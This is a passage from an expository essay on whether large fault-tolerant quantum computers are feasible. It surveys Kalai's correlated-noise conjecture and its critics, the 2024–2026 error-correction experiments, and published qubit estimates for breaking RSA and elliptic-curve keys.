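Error correction depends on joint errors being rare. In a machine with *n* qubits, one layer of gates can act on at most *n*/2 pairs, but there are about *n*²/2 pairs. Most pairs have therefore not interacted for many rounds, and in the standard theory correction has already removed almost all their earlier joint errors. Kalai extends his conjecture to any two qubits that would become entangled if someone measured all the others. He expects this to include many or even most of the pairs in an error-correcting code, so the machine would keep producing joint errors while it held the encoded state.

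A small theorem of Kalai's shows how damaging this would be. In his model, each pair of qubits has an error with probability *t*, divided equally among an error on the first qubit only, on the second only and on both. If *t* is 0.005, each qubit has an error one time in 300, so a block of 1,000 qubits averages about three errors per round. But these pair probabilities require at least a third of the block to fail together at least once in about 1,200 rounds. With independent errors, that many qubits would fail together less than once in 10⁵⁰⁰ rounds. A larger code would not help, because the number of qubits that fail together grows with the code.

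Existing machines could test the conjecture with three or four qubits. Experimenters would have to treat the three-qubit procedure as a single gate between qubits 1 and 3, run it on 16 combinations of starting states, and calculate from the results how often both qubits fail together. Examining only the finished Bell pair wouldn't be enough, because erasing one of its qubits leaves the same random state as erasing both. On the standard assumptions, halving the gate error rate would divide the rate of joint failures by four, whereas Kalai expects that rate only to halve.

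Error-correction experiments offer another test, because joint errors should produce rounds in which unusually many checks fail at once. Kalai knows of no experiment that has settled the question. A critic remarked that few experimenters will spend time on something they consider so unlikely, and Kalai calls this "a fair assessment".

Kalai arrived at his conjecture by trying to "reverse engineer" a condition on noise that would make fault tolerance fail, not by trying to explain a puzzling measurement. He proposes no mechanism, and thinks the causes may differ between machines and may largely be ones engineers already know. He also says he never saw the conjecture by itself as a reason for people to change their minds about quantum computers. The conjecture could still be true, but its origin means the case for it depends almost entirely on future tests.

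### Replies to Kalai

The quantum information theorist Aram Harrow debated Kalai on a computer science blog from January to October 2012. In their closing statements, published as *Quantum Supremacy or Classical Control?* (2012), Harrow called Kalai's claims "pre-conjectures". He said Kalai could state his conclusion precisely but could not name a specific fact of microscopic physics that would lead to it. Harrow also objected that the claims refer to the operation someone intends a device to perform, when a law of physics is unlikely to depend on intentions.

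Shor made a similar objection in a comment. He wrote that for the noise to defeat every code, the universe would have to know which code the machine was using, which "attributes both more intelligence and more malice to the universe" than he could believe. Kalai answered that each code might need its own special-purpose machine, whose workings could determine both the code and the noise without any malice.

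Another objection was that noise which depends on whether qubits are entangled would violate the linearity of quantum mechanics. Kalai replies that the physical process that creates entanglement also creates the shared noise, and that this noise is the same for every input, so it does not depend on whether the qubits are entangled. This makes the conjecture consistent with quantum mechanics, but he still has to explain why indirect methods of entangling qubits should always be as noisy as direct ones.

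Kalai gave a less satisfying answer to Fitzsimons's argument that particles interact only in pairs. He thinks such facts should emerge from a model of noise rather than be assumed at the start. But physicists have tested these interactions thoroughly, so a theory of noise that doesn't assume them must still reproduce them, and Kalai has not yet shown that his does.

Harrow and Steve Flammia refuted a separate conjecture of Kalai's during the debate, as Kalai acknowledged. In *The Quantum Super PAC*, Harrow (2012) argued that even if everything that can be correlated is correlated, people with unlimited resources could build a quantum computer. If so, a quantum computer would be possible in principle despite Kalai's noise, but the noise could still make building one take impractically many resources, which would defeat premise 5.

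In 2015 Kalai and Greg Kuperberg proved that fault tolerance can survive even noise that spreads from qubit to qubit. Noise of the type Kalai had proposed could prevent fault tolerance only if the errors at each moment depended on what the machine does later as well as on what it has already done. Kuperberg regarded this as a successful answer to Kalai's skepticism, but Kalai thought it only clarified what the noise would have to be like.

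More recently, in an interview with Yuval Boger of the company QuEra, Aaronson suggested that Kalai takes the impossibility of quantum computing as an axiom and works backwards to the noise that would cause it. In *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing*, Kalai (2026) agreed that this is "essentially accurate" for his work on correlated errors.

Aaronson and Kalai disagreed about what Kalai had predicted. According to Aaronson, Kalai expected a thousand gates, each 99.9% accurate, to do much worse together than 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The random-circuit experiments found no such excess of errors. Kalai says that he never predicted one. The 37% figure is the chance that a run has no errors, and it doesn't measure how many qubits each error affects. If an error affects thirty qubits instead of two, the share of error-free runs stays the same, but a code that could correct the two-qubit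 error may be unable to correct the larger one.

Kalai is right about this, so those experiments do not refute him. He agrees, though, that the pattern is encouraging if confirmed. Aaronson said that any remaining obstacle would have to be entirely new and appear only with millions of gates. Kalai replied that his predictions should already be visible with hundreds or thousands of gates, and perhaps with tens. Current machines can run circuits of that size, so his conjecture is much easier to refute than most objections to quantum computing.

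### Dyakonov's objections

Dyakonov argues, without proposing a law of noise, that physical quantities are continuous, that nobody can set or measure them exactly, and that theorists treat 0 and 1 like the positions of a switch. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that transistors are also analogue devices with errors and instabilities, so the same reasoning would seem to rule out ordinary computers. The comparison shows that continuity alone is not an obstacle, although it is not exact, because a quantum computer needs parity checks to remove small errors.

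Aaronson complained in early 2013 that Dyakonov scrutinized only the supporters of quantum computing. He added that Dyakonov showed no interest in what else would have to be true about physics if large quantum computers could not work.

Dyakonov ended his paper with the story of Nasreddin, who promised the Sultan to teach a donkey to read. He wrote that a modern Nasreddin could point out that no theorem forbids donkeys to read, and that a failure would reveal new laws of nature. In his reply to the paper, Aaronson said that someone who failed with donkeys could try other animals and might eventually build a reading machine. Experimenters have similarly tried many kinds of qubit.

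The point of the donkey story is fair, since the absence of a known prohibition is only weak evidence that a machine can be built. But Dyakonov did not say how noisy real devices would be, so experiments could not prove him wrong on that. He wrongly predicted that quantum computing was nearing its end, reasoning that big bubbles in science typically last about 20 years. His question about how closely real machines meet the theorem's conditions was better, and experimenters have since started to answer it with measurements.

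### Google's memory experiment

Error-correcting codes are good at detecting correlated noise because they fail when several errors occur together. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google reported the first clear demonstration of a surface code operating below its threshold. The distance-7 code used 101 of the chip's 105 superconducting qubits, with 49 holding the data, 48 carrying out the checks and 4 helping to remove leakage.

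The team stored a known logical state in the distance-7 code, ran up to 250 correction cycles of 1.1 microseconds each, measured the data qubits, and compared the decoded result with the original state. For comparison, it repeated this with four distance-5 codes and nine distance-3 codes on parts of the same chip. These runs produced the figures used earlier, an error rate of 0.143% per cycle at distance 7 and an improvement factor of 2.14. The distance-7 code kept its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

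A separate test addressed Dyakonov's concern about drift. On a 72-qubit chip, the team repeated the comparison between distance-3 and distance-5 codes 16 times over 15 hours, recalibrating after every four runs. The improvement factor averaged 2.18 and showed little sign of deteriorating between calibrations.

The noise was not fully independent, however. When the team deliberately added errors, the logical error rate at distance 7 should have varied as the fourth power of the physical error rate, but the measured exponents were about 80% of the theoretical ones. An exponent of 3.2 instead of 4 means halving the physical error rate divides the logical rate by about 9 instead of 16. The team suspects that extra correlations are responsible. It attributes about 17% of its estimated error budget to known correlated sources, but the model that includes them still predicted an improvement factor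 20% higher than the measured one.

Leakage causes correlated errors, because a leaked qubit can disturb its neighbours for many cycles. When the team switched on a procedure that removes leakage from the data qubits, the checks detected only 12% fewer errors, but the improvement factor between distances 3 and 5 rose by 35%. Engineers can therefore reduce at least some correlated noise, and doing so helps more than the small drop in detected errors would imply.

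### Error bursts

To look for rarer failures, Google used a repetition code, which protects against only one kind of flip but reaches much lower error rates with the same hardware. The team ran a distance-29 version for 20 billion cycles, which took about five and a half hours.

On an earlier Google chip, making repetition codes larger stopped reducing the error rate once it reached about one in a million per cycle. About every ten seconds, a high-energy impact, probably from a cosmic ray or similar radiation, disturbed many qubits at once. Google then redesigned the Josephson junctions, the thin barriers between superconductors on which its qubits depend, to make the chip more resistant to impacts. The error rate at which larger codes stopped helping fell to about one in ten billion per cycle.

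This is good evidence for premise 4, because a source of correlated noise that would have made long computations impossible turned out to depend on the chip's design. Kalai's conjecture does not cover cosmic rays, so this is not direct evidence against it.

Six times during the run at the new floor, the team saw errors surge in a neighbourhood of about 30 qubits and die away over roughly 400 microseconds, or about 360 cycles. These bursts came about once an hour, and their cause was unknown at publication. They occurred about once in three billion cycles, far too rarely to be the noise that Kalai predicts. In his model, a large part of the code would fail together about once in a thousand cycles.

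Bursts could still be a serious problem for a large machine. If their number grows in proportion to the number of qubits, a million-qubit machine made from the same hardware would have about four every second. Much depends on how well bigger codes can withstand them. A burst affecting thirty qubits would hit about half of the 57 qubits in a distance-29 repetition code, but only about 2% of the 1,457 in a distance-27 surface code. A large surface code might therefore survive a burst that destroys the information in the repetition code, but nobody has yet built a surface code large enough to test this.

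### The best results of 2026

The lowest logical error rates of 2026 come from Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios processor. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) stored two logical qubits in only 20 data qubits. This is possible partly because ions can move around the processor, so any two can interact. Each logical qubit had an error about once in 22,000 cycles. When the team discarded the 0.4% of runs with the lowest decoder confidence, the rate fell to about once in 110,000 cycles.

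A month later, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported an error rate of five in a million. Hughes (2026) covered the result for Live Science in November, in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. The team used the colour code, a relative of the surface code that makes some logical gates easier. Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 used 13, 37 and 73 physical qubits, including the qubits for the checks. Each run lasted 20 cycles.

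| Distance | Runs | Failures | Logical error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,840 | 178 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 5 | 21,600 | 17 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 7 | 29,000 | 3 | 1 in 200,000 |

Each increase in distance divided the error rate by about 12, compared with 2.14 in Google's experiment. Only three failures occurred at distance 7, so the error rate there could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But the trend is clear, since the failure rate per run fell by a factor of about 100 between distances 3 and 7.

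Much of the improvement came from controlling leakage. Each barium ion has six energy levels close to the two that represent 0 and 1, and an ion that strays into one of those six can spread errors to other ions. The team used laser pulses to return stray ions to the original two levels, which cut the leaked fraction by a factor of 6.5 and, at distance 5, reduced the logical error rate eightfold.

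Kalai's model permits a rough comparison with these results. The distance-7 code has 37 data qubits and ran for 580,000 cycles. If his *t* equals the error rate of Helios's two-qubit gates, about 0.0008, and every pair of data qubits is affected equally, at least a third of the data qubits would have to fail together about once in 6,700 cycles, or roughly 90 times in all. Failures that large leave the stored value nearly random, so about half of them should have flipped it. The team would then have seen more than 40 flips, but it saw three. To fit the data, *t* would have to be at most a fifth of the gate error rate.

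This does not refute the conjecture, because Kalai says only that the two rates are comparable, without specifying a ratio. But each further reduction in the logical error rate would require him to make *t* smaller still, and soon the two rates could not reasonably be called comparable. Helios has also run both a surface code and the compact code of Berthusen and colleagues, which weakens Kalai's answer to Shor that each code might need its own special machine.

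Lavasani and colleagues found that each check's result was correlated only with results from the same cycle and the cycles immediately before and after, so they saw no sign of long-lasting errors. A more useful test of Kalai's conjecture would be to count how many checks fail together within a single cycle and see whether very large numbers occur too often. Kalai says he would also like to examine the data from Google's surface-code experiment, as he did with Google's 2019 data.

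Storing information is easier than computing with it. Many codes can carry out Clifford gates fairly directly. These include the Hadamard gate and the gate that flips one qubit when another is 1, but they are not enough for every quantum algorithm. Most designs add the T gate, which rotates the phase of one amplitude by an eighth of a circle and usually requires a specially prepared extra state. Perlin and colleagues measured an error rate of about one in 370 for a fault-tolerant T gate on an older Quantinuum processor. Their largest circuit used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, and its results were better than random guessing but still very noisy.

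| Logical operation | Experiment | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for one cycle | Google, distance 7 | 1 in 700 |
| Storage for one cycle | Berthusen and colleagues | 1 in 22,000 |
| Storage for one cycle | Lavasani and colleagues, distance 7 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Two-qubit Clifford operation | Berthusen and colleagues | 1 in 3,600 |
| Two-qubit Clifford operation | Lavasani and colleagues, distance 5 | 1 in 14,000 |
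| T gate | Perlin and colleagues | 1 in 370 |

Without encoding, Helios makes an error in about one in 1,000 two-qubit Clifford operations. Error correction therefore now improves computation as well as storage, at least for these gates. The T gate result used a distance-3 code on different hardware, so it does not show how well Helios could do with a larger code. According to Lavasani and colleagues, the main component still to be demonstrated is a T gate whose error rate falls as the code grows.

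### What ordinary noise can hide

Supporters often point out that none of these experiments has found an unexpected kind of noise. In the comments on his December 2025 post, Aaronson told a reader that circuits with several thousand operations had shown no departure from the usual predictions. Craig Gidney, a specialist in quantum error correction, warned against relying on this. He replied that existing experiments would probably not have detected a departure even if one exists.

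His example was Google's chip design. Impacts had once limited repetition codes to one error in a million cycles, which would be disastrous for a long computation. But the surface code in the same paper had an error rate of about one in 700 cycles. One extra error in a million cycles would have increased that rate by only 0.07% of its value, and the measurement uncertainty was about 2%. The experimenters could not have found the problem from the error rate alone, though they might have noticed that the errors came in slightly irregular clusters.

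The 2026 results make such a problem easier to detect, because one failure per million cycles would account for about a fifth of the new error rate on Helios. But only three failures occurred in total, so nobody could tell whether one of them had an unusual cause.

Gidney's test is whether a quantum computer can reach an error rate of one in a trillion logical Clifford operations. He argues that ordinary failures would then be so rare that an unexpected kind would be obvious without complicated statistics. He intends to declare victory over Kalai and the other skeptics when a machine reaches roughly this rate, and he puts the probability that at least one group will do so before 2030 above 90%. Aaronson answered that he had left open the possibility of surprises in larger circuits.

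The best Clifford result has an error rate about 70 million times Gidney's target. In that experiment, increasing the distance from 3 to 5 divided the error rate by about nine. If each further increase of 2 did the same, reaching the target would require distance 23, or about 800 physical qubits per logical qubit, whereas Helios has 98 physical qubits in total. The calculation also assumes that no new kind of error appears as the distance increases, which is what the test is meant to check.

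Confirming such a low rate would also take a long time. At 1.1 microseconds per cycle, a superconducting machine takes about 13 days to run a trillion cycles. Ion machines are thousands of times slower, so running that many on a single logical qubit would take a century or more. Experimenters would have to run many logical qubits in parallel or find an indirect way to estimate the rate.

The checks can reveal faults that don't show up in the logical error rate. Early in the Helios experiment, certain checks failed too often in particular cycles. The team traced this to mistakes in how the control software tracked the qubits' phases, and fixed them. The code had been correcting the resulting errors so well that they hardly affected the final results.

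### Hidden correlations and energy costs

Another proposal is to look for correlated noise in a machine's electricity use. In *The Threshold Theorem in Watts*, Hagar (2026) points out that the theorem leaves out much of the work that keeps noise weak and nearly independent. Engineers have to recalibrate drifting qubits, cool the machine, run the decoder and apply control pulses to idle qubits. One experiment that Hagar cites needed up to about 484 such pulses per cycle. In another, leaving a single two-qubit gate uncalibrated for eight hours more than doubled the logical error rate.

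Hagar, a philosopher of physics at Indiana University, wants experimenters to measure how much extra power they need each time they reduce the logical error rate by a factor of ten. The measurement would include the refrigerator, the control electronics, the decoder and the time lost to recalibration. If the noise meets the theorem's conditions, he expects the extra power to stay nearly constant as machines grow. If hidden correlations persist, engineers will have to work harder in each generation to suppress them, and the extra power will increase. If it stayed constant across two generations of hardware, with ten times as many qubits in the second, Hagar would accept that his concerns were wrong. He says this result would also be evidence against Kalai's conjecture.

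The measurement would be useful, but "nearly flat" is the wrong prediction for the surface code. With Google's improvement factor of 2.14, going from distance 7 to distance 27 takes about 410 extra physical qubits for each tenfold reduction in the error rate, and going from distance 27 to distance 51 takes about 940. If power use is proportional to the number of qubits, the extra power needed for each tenfold reduction more than doubles even when every error is independent, so experimenters would have to look for a rise beyond this one. Power use that rose no faster than the number of qubits would be good evidence that correlated noise is under control. A faster rise would be much harder to interpret, because experimenters would have to rule out ordinary causes such as inefficient wiring or cooling.

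## From physically possible to buildable

Premise 5 is that people can build a large enough machine at an acceptable cost within a stated time. Some supporters of quantum computing treat this as a detail to settle after everyone agrees that the laws of physics allow the machine. David Deutsch, who described the universal quantum computer in 1985, has since defended a general principle that seems to justify this attitude.

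### Deutsch's principle

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If there were a physical change that no law forbade but that nobody could ever bring about, however much they knew, every attempt would fail. That would be a testable regularity without exceptions, which is a law of nature, so a law would forbid the change after all.

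The argument helps support premise 4. Deutsch's principle rules out a quantum computer that every law permits but that people could never build, even with unlimited time, materials and knowledge. So if Kalai is right that correlated noise will defeat every design, the repeated failures would point to a law physicists have not yet written down.

Engineers have budgets and deadlines, and acquiring "the right knowledge" could take a year or a thousand years. The principle applies equally to a machine with 10,000 qubits and one with 6.5 billion, so an investor who accepted it still wouldn't know which to fund, what it would cost or when it would work. A failed project wouldn't count against the principle, because Deutsch could always reply that the engineers didn't yet know enough. A resource estimate is more useful for premise 5.

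### How a resource estimate works

A resource estimate calculates how many physical qubits and how much time a computation would need. Gidney (2025) gives one for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. He assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected to its four nearest neighbours, with gates that fail once in 1,000 operations and an error-correction cycle that takes one microsecond.

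Most of the algorithm is arithmetic, which Gidney builds from Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Like the T gate, it needs specially prepared extra states, so Toffoli gates use much of the computer's resources. Gidney's version of Shor's algorithm uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over an average of about nine runs of 12 hours each.

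He then works out how reliable the logical qubits must be. The machine has almost 1,600 of them, including workspace. At a million cycles per second, a 12-hour run has about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for error. If the error rate is 10⁻¹⁵ per logical qubit per cycle, the run has a 93% chance of finishing without a logical error.

Gidney estimates that a surface code reaches this rate at distance 25. With some space between neighbouring blocks, each logical qubit then takes 2 × (25 + 1)² = 1,352 physical qubits. Logical qubits that are waiting their turn can share a denser code that needs only 430 each. The total is as follows:

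| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace and preparation of special states | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

The runs would take about five days altogether. Gidney rounds his results up to a million qubits and a week.

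The weakest part of the calculation is the error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which nobody has come close to measuring. If Google's 2024 surface code kept improving with size as it did up to distance 7, its error rate at distance 25 would be about 1.5 in a million, more than a billion times too high. Reaching 10⁻¹⁵ would require distance 81 and over 13,000 physical qubits for each active logical qubit. Gidney's machine therefore needs better qubits than Google's, and many more.

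### Why the estimates fell

Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) lists earlier estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break a 2048-bit RSA key. One from 2009 gave 6.5 billion physical qubits running for 410 days, and one from 2012 gave a billion qubits running for about a day. Gidney and Ekerå estimated 20 million qubits running for eight hours.

The 2012, 2019 and 2025 estimates all assume a flat grid, an error rate of 0.1% and a one-microsecond cycle, and the later two allow for a slower control system. Over those 13 years, the number of qubits required fell by a factor of about 1,000. Since the assumed hardware did not improve, the reduction came entirely from better algorithms, better codes and more efficient ways of preparing the special states.

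The most recent part of this fall came partly from allowing the computation to run for longer. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 1.1 billion qubit-days for the 2012 estimate, 5.9 million for 2019 and 4.5 million for 2025. The 2025 total is only slightly lower than the 2019 one because Gidney's 2025 machine uses far fewer qubits but runs for much longer. This is still progress, since a smaller machine is probably easier to build.

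An idea from the cryptographers Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher made the smaller machine possible. The computer finds a 2,048-bit number's remainders after division by many small primes, instead of holding the whole number. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, illustrate the method with 99, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17. No other number below 13 × 17 = 221 leaves both remainders, so they identify 99. The computer deals with one prime at a time, reusing the same qubits, and adds up an approximate answer in a register of 33 qubits. This cut the number of logical qubits from over 6,000 to about 1,400. The original version needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney reduced to 6.5 billion.

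Two further estimates appeared in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated for Google that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 18 to 23 minutes. The best earlier design needed about 9 million qubits. Google again assumed a flat grid and an error rate of 0.1%. The team kept its circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. It published a cryptographic proof that it has a circuit for the main arithmetic step that gave correct answers on 9,000 random inputs. The proof supports the number of logical qubits and gates, but the number of physical qubits still depends on the assumptions about hardware.

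On the same day, a group from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and its new company, Oratomic, published *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Their design uses neutral atoms held in place by laser beams. Lasers can also move the atoms and bring any two together, so the machine can use codes whose checks link distant qubits. These codes need far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit than the surface code does. In the largest one, 5,278 atoms hold 1,480 logical qubits, or fewer than four atoms per logical qubit, not counting the atoms that carry out the checks.

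The team found its codes with the help of a large language model. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers gave the model a mathematical description of this family of codes, and it produced an unusually good one and an efficient program for decoding it. An earlier code from the same family needed 12 physical qubits per logical qubit. The researchers know only that the new code's distance is at most 24, and they extrapolated its lowest error rates from simulations at higher error rates.

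The small atomic machines would be slow. Breaking an elliptic-curve key would take 264 days with about 12,000 atoms. With 26,000 it would take 10 days, which the paper's abstract describes as "just a few days". Breaking an RSA key would take about a century with 10,000 atoms and 97 days with 102,000. The team calls its estimates for the faster designs preliminary, because they rely on running up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once by methods that researchers have tested only in much smaller simulations.

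An estimate can also fall because it is based on better hardware. The French company Alice & Bob is developing "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that rarely flip between 0 and 1 by accident, so most of the error correction can go to phase flips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 22,593 of them could break an RSA key in 3.14 days. This assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without accidentally flipping between 0 and 1, far longer than anyone has measured. If the time were one hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Much of the design's advantage over Gidney's therefore comes from the assumed hardware.

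Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to reduce his estimate of the qubits needed another tenfold without assuming better hardware. So far he has been right. In November 2026, Sharma and Lau applied their improved circuits to his hardware model and still needed just under a million qubits, although the run time fell to 2.7 days. They borrowed some techniques from another group, which found its circuits with a search guided by a language model.

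| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, listed by Gidney and Ekerå | RSA | 6.5 billion | 410 days | Flat grid, 0.2% errors |
| 2012, listed by Gidney and Ekerå | RSA | 1 billion | 1.1 days | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 2019, Gidney and Ekerå | RSA | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| 2025, Gidney | RSA | Under 1 million | 5 days | Same as 2019 |
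| March 2026, Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Same as 2019 |
| March 2026, Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, about 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| March 2026, Cain and colleagues | RSA | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, slightly under 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond cycle |
| October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |
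| November 2026, Sharma and Lau | RSA | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same as 2019 |

### What machines could do in late 2026

The largest processors in regular use had about 100 to a few hundred qubits, but the number of qubits is a poor guide to what a machine can do. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading processors by the largest random circuit that each could run successfully, meaning that at least 61% of the ideal signal survived on average.

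Google's 105-qubit Willow chip managed 216 operations, and IBM's 156-qubit Boston chip managed 204. Quantinuum's ion processors managed 1,320 on the 56-qubit H2 and 1,504 on the 98-qubit Helios. All four achieved their best results with only 6 to 16 of their qubits. IBM's chip had the most qubits but managed the fewest operations, partly because a qubit on a flat chip can interact directly only with its neighbours. But Google's and IBM's superconducting chips were far faster, with Willow carrying out about 20 million operations a second and Helios about 300.

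On the same scale, breaking an RSA key takes a circuit of about 250 million operations, roughly 170,000 times Helios's score. Error correction is meant to close this gap, but does not yet do so for general circuits. When the team encoded up to eight logical qubits on Helios, using a simple distance-3 code with full fault tolerance, the score fell to 40 operations. The record-low error rates on the same processor came from larger codes that stored information or applied only Clifford gates.

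Proctor and colleagues did not test neutral atoms. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have carried out fault-tolerant operations on systems of up to about 500 atoms, with errors at about half the threshold. Another group has held 6,100 atoms in place but has not computed with them.

| | Superconducting | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 156 (IBM) | 98 (Quantinuum) | About 500 computing; 6,100 held in place |
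| Two-qubit gate error rate | About 0.18% (IBM) | About 0.08% | Overall noise about half the threshold |
| Logical qubits in one computation | 64, with error detection only (IBM) | 12, with fault-tolerant components | 48, with error detection only (Harvard, 2023) |
| Time for one correction cycle | About 1 microsecond | Thousands of times longer | Several milliseconds |
| Correction cycles in a leading test | 1 million, or about one second (Google) | 20 (Quantinuum) | Far short of the days a long computation needs |

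### The 70-logical-qubit calculation

In a December 2026 news report, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, Rojas (2026) writes that IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 error-corrected logical qubits that autumn for a task beyond any supercomputer. That would be several times as many logical qubits as in the ion experiments.

IBM (2026) first made the claim in a press release on 30 July, where it also referred to a "new error correction method". The underlying paper is *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which the team has since revised. The revised version describes 64 encoded qubits on 76 physical ones, 12 of which serve as checks.

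Twelve spare qubits are far too few to correct errors in 64 others, so in this experiment they only detected errors. The team discarded every run in which a check failed and kept about one in 2,600. The remaining runs behaved as if the two-qubit gates were about ten times more reliable than they were, and the final state had a fidelity of at least 35%. The team collected 1,389 usable results in about 15 minutes.

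This is an impressive result for a current chip, but the method does not extend to long computations. A circuit with twice as many opportunities for error would leave about one usable run in 7 million. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

The claim about supercomputers has also changed. Other researchers simulated the circuit in the paper's earlier version, evidently the 70-qubit one, in about 159 hours on a single graphics processor. They also confirmed the team's estimate of the fidelity. IBM's group then joined the ends of its line of qubits into a ring, which blocks the shortcut they used, and estimates that the new circuit is beyond current simulation methods.

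### Predicting a machine from its parts

Quantum theory helps engineers predict how a whole machine will perform from measurements of its parts. Martiel and colleagues simulated their circuits using error rates of 0.18% per two-qubit gate and 0.1% per readout, along with a measured decay rate for idle qubits. The simulated results closely matched the experiment, so the team could choose its checks on an ordinary computer before running anything on the chip.

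The scores reported by Proctor and colleagues fit the rule used for the random-circuit experiments, which multiplies the success rates of the parts. If each operation fails with probability ε, the surviving signal after *s* operations is about e^(−*s*ε). It falls to e^(−1/2) (61%) when *s* is 1/(2ε). Helios's score of 1,504 corresponds to an average error rate of about one in 3,000. As expected, that is lower than the rate for its two-qubit gates, because the average includes single-qubit operations, which fail less often.

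For the 250 million operations of a codebreaking run, the same rule requires an error rate of about two in a billion, which only error correction could achieve. Resource estimates also show how much each improvement would help. Pappalardo and colleagues find that doubling the rate of phase flips would increase the size of their machine from 22,593 to 25,673 qubits, so on their assumptions a modest shortfall in quality would be tolerable.

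The accuracy of these predictions depends on the list of errors that goes into them. Google's model of its surface code, for example, predicted better performance than the device achieved, even though the model included the known correlated errors. The predictions also start from parts that already exist or are assumed to exist in the future, but many of the difficulties are in making those parts and keeping them running.

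### Difficulties outside the theory

Gidney assumes the same error rate for every gate, but error rates vary across real chips. Martiel and colleagues had to select 76 good qubits from the 156 on IBM's chip. If one qubit in 1,000 is unusable, a 100-qubit chip has about a 90% chance of having no unusable qubits, while a million-qubit machine has about 1,000 of them. Engineers would have to build the machine from smaller chips that they had tested separately, or find error-correcting codes that tolerate unusable qubits.

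Superconducting qubits work only near absolute zero, and each usually has at least one control line from electronics outside the refrigerator. A million such lines would take up too much space and bring in too much heat, so a large machine needs a different way to control its qubits. Denser codes reduce the number of qubits but make the wiring harder. Babbush and colleagues point out that one such design needs each qubit to connect to seven others, some far away, which nobody has demonstrated on a superconducting chip. Another needs ten connections per qubit. They think a plain grid of half a million qubits is probably easier to build than a chip with under 100,000 qubits and such complicated wiring.

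Neutral atoms avoid the wiring problem, but their two-qubit gates need such intense laser light that experimenters have performed the best ones only in regions of a few hundred atoms. Cain and colleagues note that the laser in present experiments does useful work only 0.1% of the time, and suggest sweeping its beam across the array to reach up to 1,000 times as many atoms. Atoms also escape from their traps, so a long computation needs a steady supply of replacements. Separate experiments have shown continuous reloading, precise gates and large arrays, but nobody has combined them all at the necessary scale.

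Decoding may slow the machine down even if every qubit works. Google's estimate for breaking elliptic-curve keys assumes that the control system responds within 10 microseconds. In Google's 2024 experiment, decoding a small distance-5 code in real time took 63 microseconds on average. With a delay that long, the shortest run would take nearly two hours instead of 18 minutes.

The dense codes are harder to decode. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives a decoding time of 30 to 100 milliseconds. In Cain and colleagues' smaller designs, each logical measurement takes about 13 milliseconds. If every measurement had to wait for the decoder, the 264-day computation would take between two and six years. Better decoders could remove most of this delay, and the one the language model found may be a first step.

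The machine must also run without a serious breakdown, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so the computer can't save its work and resume later. One of Gidney's 12-hour runs has 43 billion correction cycles, and the ten-day atomic computation has about 860 million. Cain and colleagues assume a complete cycle takes one millisecond, but it took several in the experiment they build on. At five milliseconds per cycle, the ten-day computation would take fifty days, and the 97-day computation for RSA would take 16 months.

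Jeff Thompson, a physicist at Princeton University, told Quanta Magazine that the Caltech group had made "aggressive assumptions" about speed. Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wants to see a million rounds of error correction on 100 or 1,000 qubits first. Both work with companies that compete with the Caltech group's own, but Saffman's test is reasonable and would settle much of the question.

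None of these estimates includes a price. At the arbitrary $1,000 per qubit used earlier, the 26,000-atom machine would cost $26 million and Gidney's almost $1 billion. The actual price per qubit will differ between the two, and lasers, refrigerators and staff cost money however many qubits there are. A machine's value also depends on its speed. One that takes 97 days to break an RSA key could break fewer than four a year, which might interest an intelligence agency but few other buyers.

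### Microsoft's topological qubit

Most companies start with noisy qubits and protect the information with an error-correcting code. Microsoft wants to build some of the protection into the qubit itself. According to theory, a thin superconducting wire under the right conditions has a quantum state called a Majorana mode at each end. The two modes store information that neither end holds on its own, so a disturbance at one end cannot easily damage it. A machine made of such *topological qubits* might need much less error correction.

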